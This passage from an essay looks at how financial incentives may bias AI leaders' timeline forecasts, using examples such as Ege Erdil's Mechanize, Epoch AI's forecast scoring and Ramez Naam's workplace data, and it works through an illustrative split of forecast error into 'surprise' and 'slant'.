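Ege Erdil's stake is easier to identify because he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that sells AI developers simulated workplaces where models can practise office tasks. He is known for arguing that full automation is decades away. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. This was a slow forecast for an insider in late 2026.

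Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, expects automation to take a long time, but his company loses little by that view. A frontier lab with $895 billion of commitments needs customers soon. Mechanize needs labs to keep buying training material, and slower automation gives them more years to do so. When its founders launched it in 2025, they put the market at more than $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays in wages. So people in the same industry can have incentives to predict different dates.

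Scored forecasts don't yet show whether Erdil or the AI Futures Project is closer to being right. The two disagree less about test scores than about what the scores mean, because Erdil doubts that high scores bring full automation much closer. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted 2025's results about equally well. Ajeya Cotra, who did some of the best-known outside work on timelines, finished third among the 421 forecasters. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her 2020 estimate, which centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. She worked for a charitable foundation, so having no obvious financial interest in a lab's valuation didn't prevent a large error.

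Evidence from real work may separate the two camps sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and clean-energy investor Ramez Naam, compares the fast forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on their own projects. Naam found that the length of task AI could reliably finish inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the original AI 2027 scenario implied. On METR's standard tests, by contrast, AI reached the three-hour mark about eight months earlier than most people had forecast. The same forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on tests and overestimate it in the workplace, and companies will base their buying decisions on workplace results.

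Outsiders have moved towards the insiders' view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. We would expect this if company leaders had seen evidence early that everyone else saw later. The shift doesn't rule out exaggeration, since outsiders could also move towards a forecast that was only partly right.

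### How a biased speaker can be accurate

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, complained in October 2025 of "over-prediction" by AI leaders and blamed their need to raise money. He thought agents would need a decade to mature. Even if Todd is right that the same leaders' forecasts have been only slightly too fast, Karpathy could still be right about their motives, because chance errors in the other direction can offset exaggeration.

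Suppose an engineer with no shares in an AI lab and a founder with billions of dollars' worth see the same internal results, and both privately expect AI to pass a certain test in December 2026. The engineer publicly says December, while the founder says June to please investors. Research then goes faster than anyone expected. Two years later they forecast when AI will pass another test, but research goes as expected.

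| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| What both privately expect | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| What the engineer says | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| What the founder says | June 2026 | June 2028 |
| What happens | June 2026 | December 2028 |
| Engineer's error | Six months too late | None |
| Founder's error | None | Six months too early |

Anyone who scored only the first test would trust the founder more, although he was the one who shaded the truth. Each person's error has two parts:

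error = surprise + slant

The surprise is the gap between what the evidence suggested and what happened, which is the same for everyone who saw that evidence. The slant is the gap between what the evidence suggested and what the speaker said. The founder's slant is six months in both cases, but the surprise hid it in the first.

Since 2024, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. This makes people who predicted rapid progress look accurate, whether they believed their forecasts or were trying to sell something. To estimate how much incentives bias founders' claims, a researcher would have to compare founders' forecasts with engineers', as in the comparison between current and former employees. Nobody has published that comparison for the AI labs.

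An investor can still use the track record without knowing whether a leader who missed a forecast was lying, too hopeful or unlucky. Suppose the range from Todd's rule also holds over longer periods, which nobody has tested, so that a leader's forecast of three years means anything from three to nine. The hypothetical lab is worth $1,378 billion if its profits start in three years and $560 billion if they start in nine. An investor who pays the higher price because of the leader's forecast could be overpaying by up to $818 billion.
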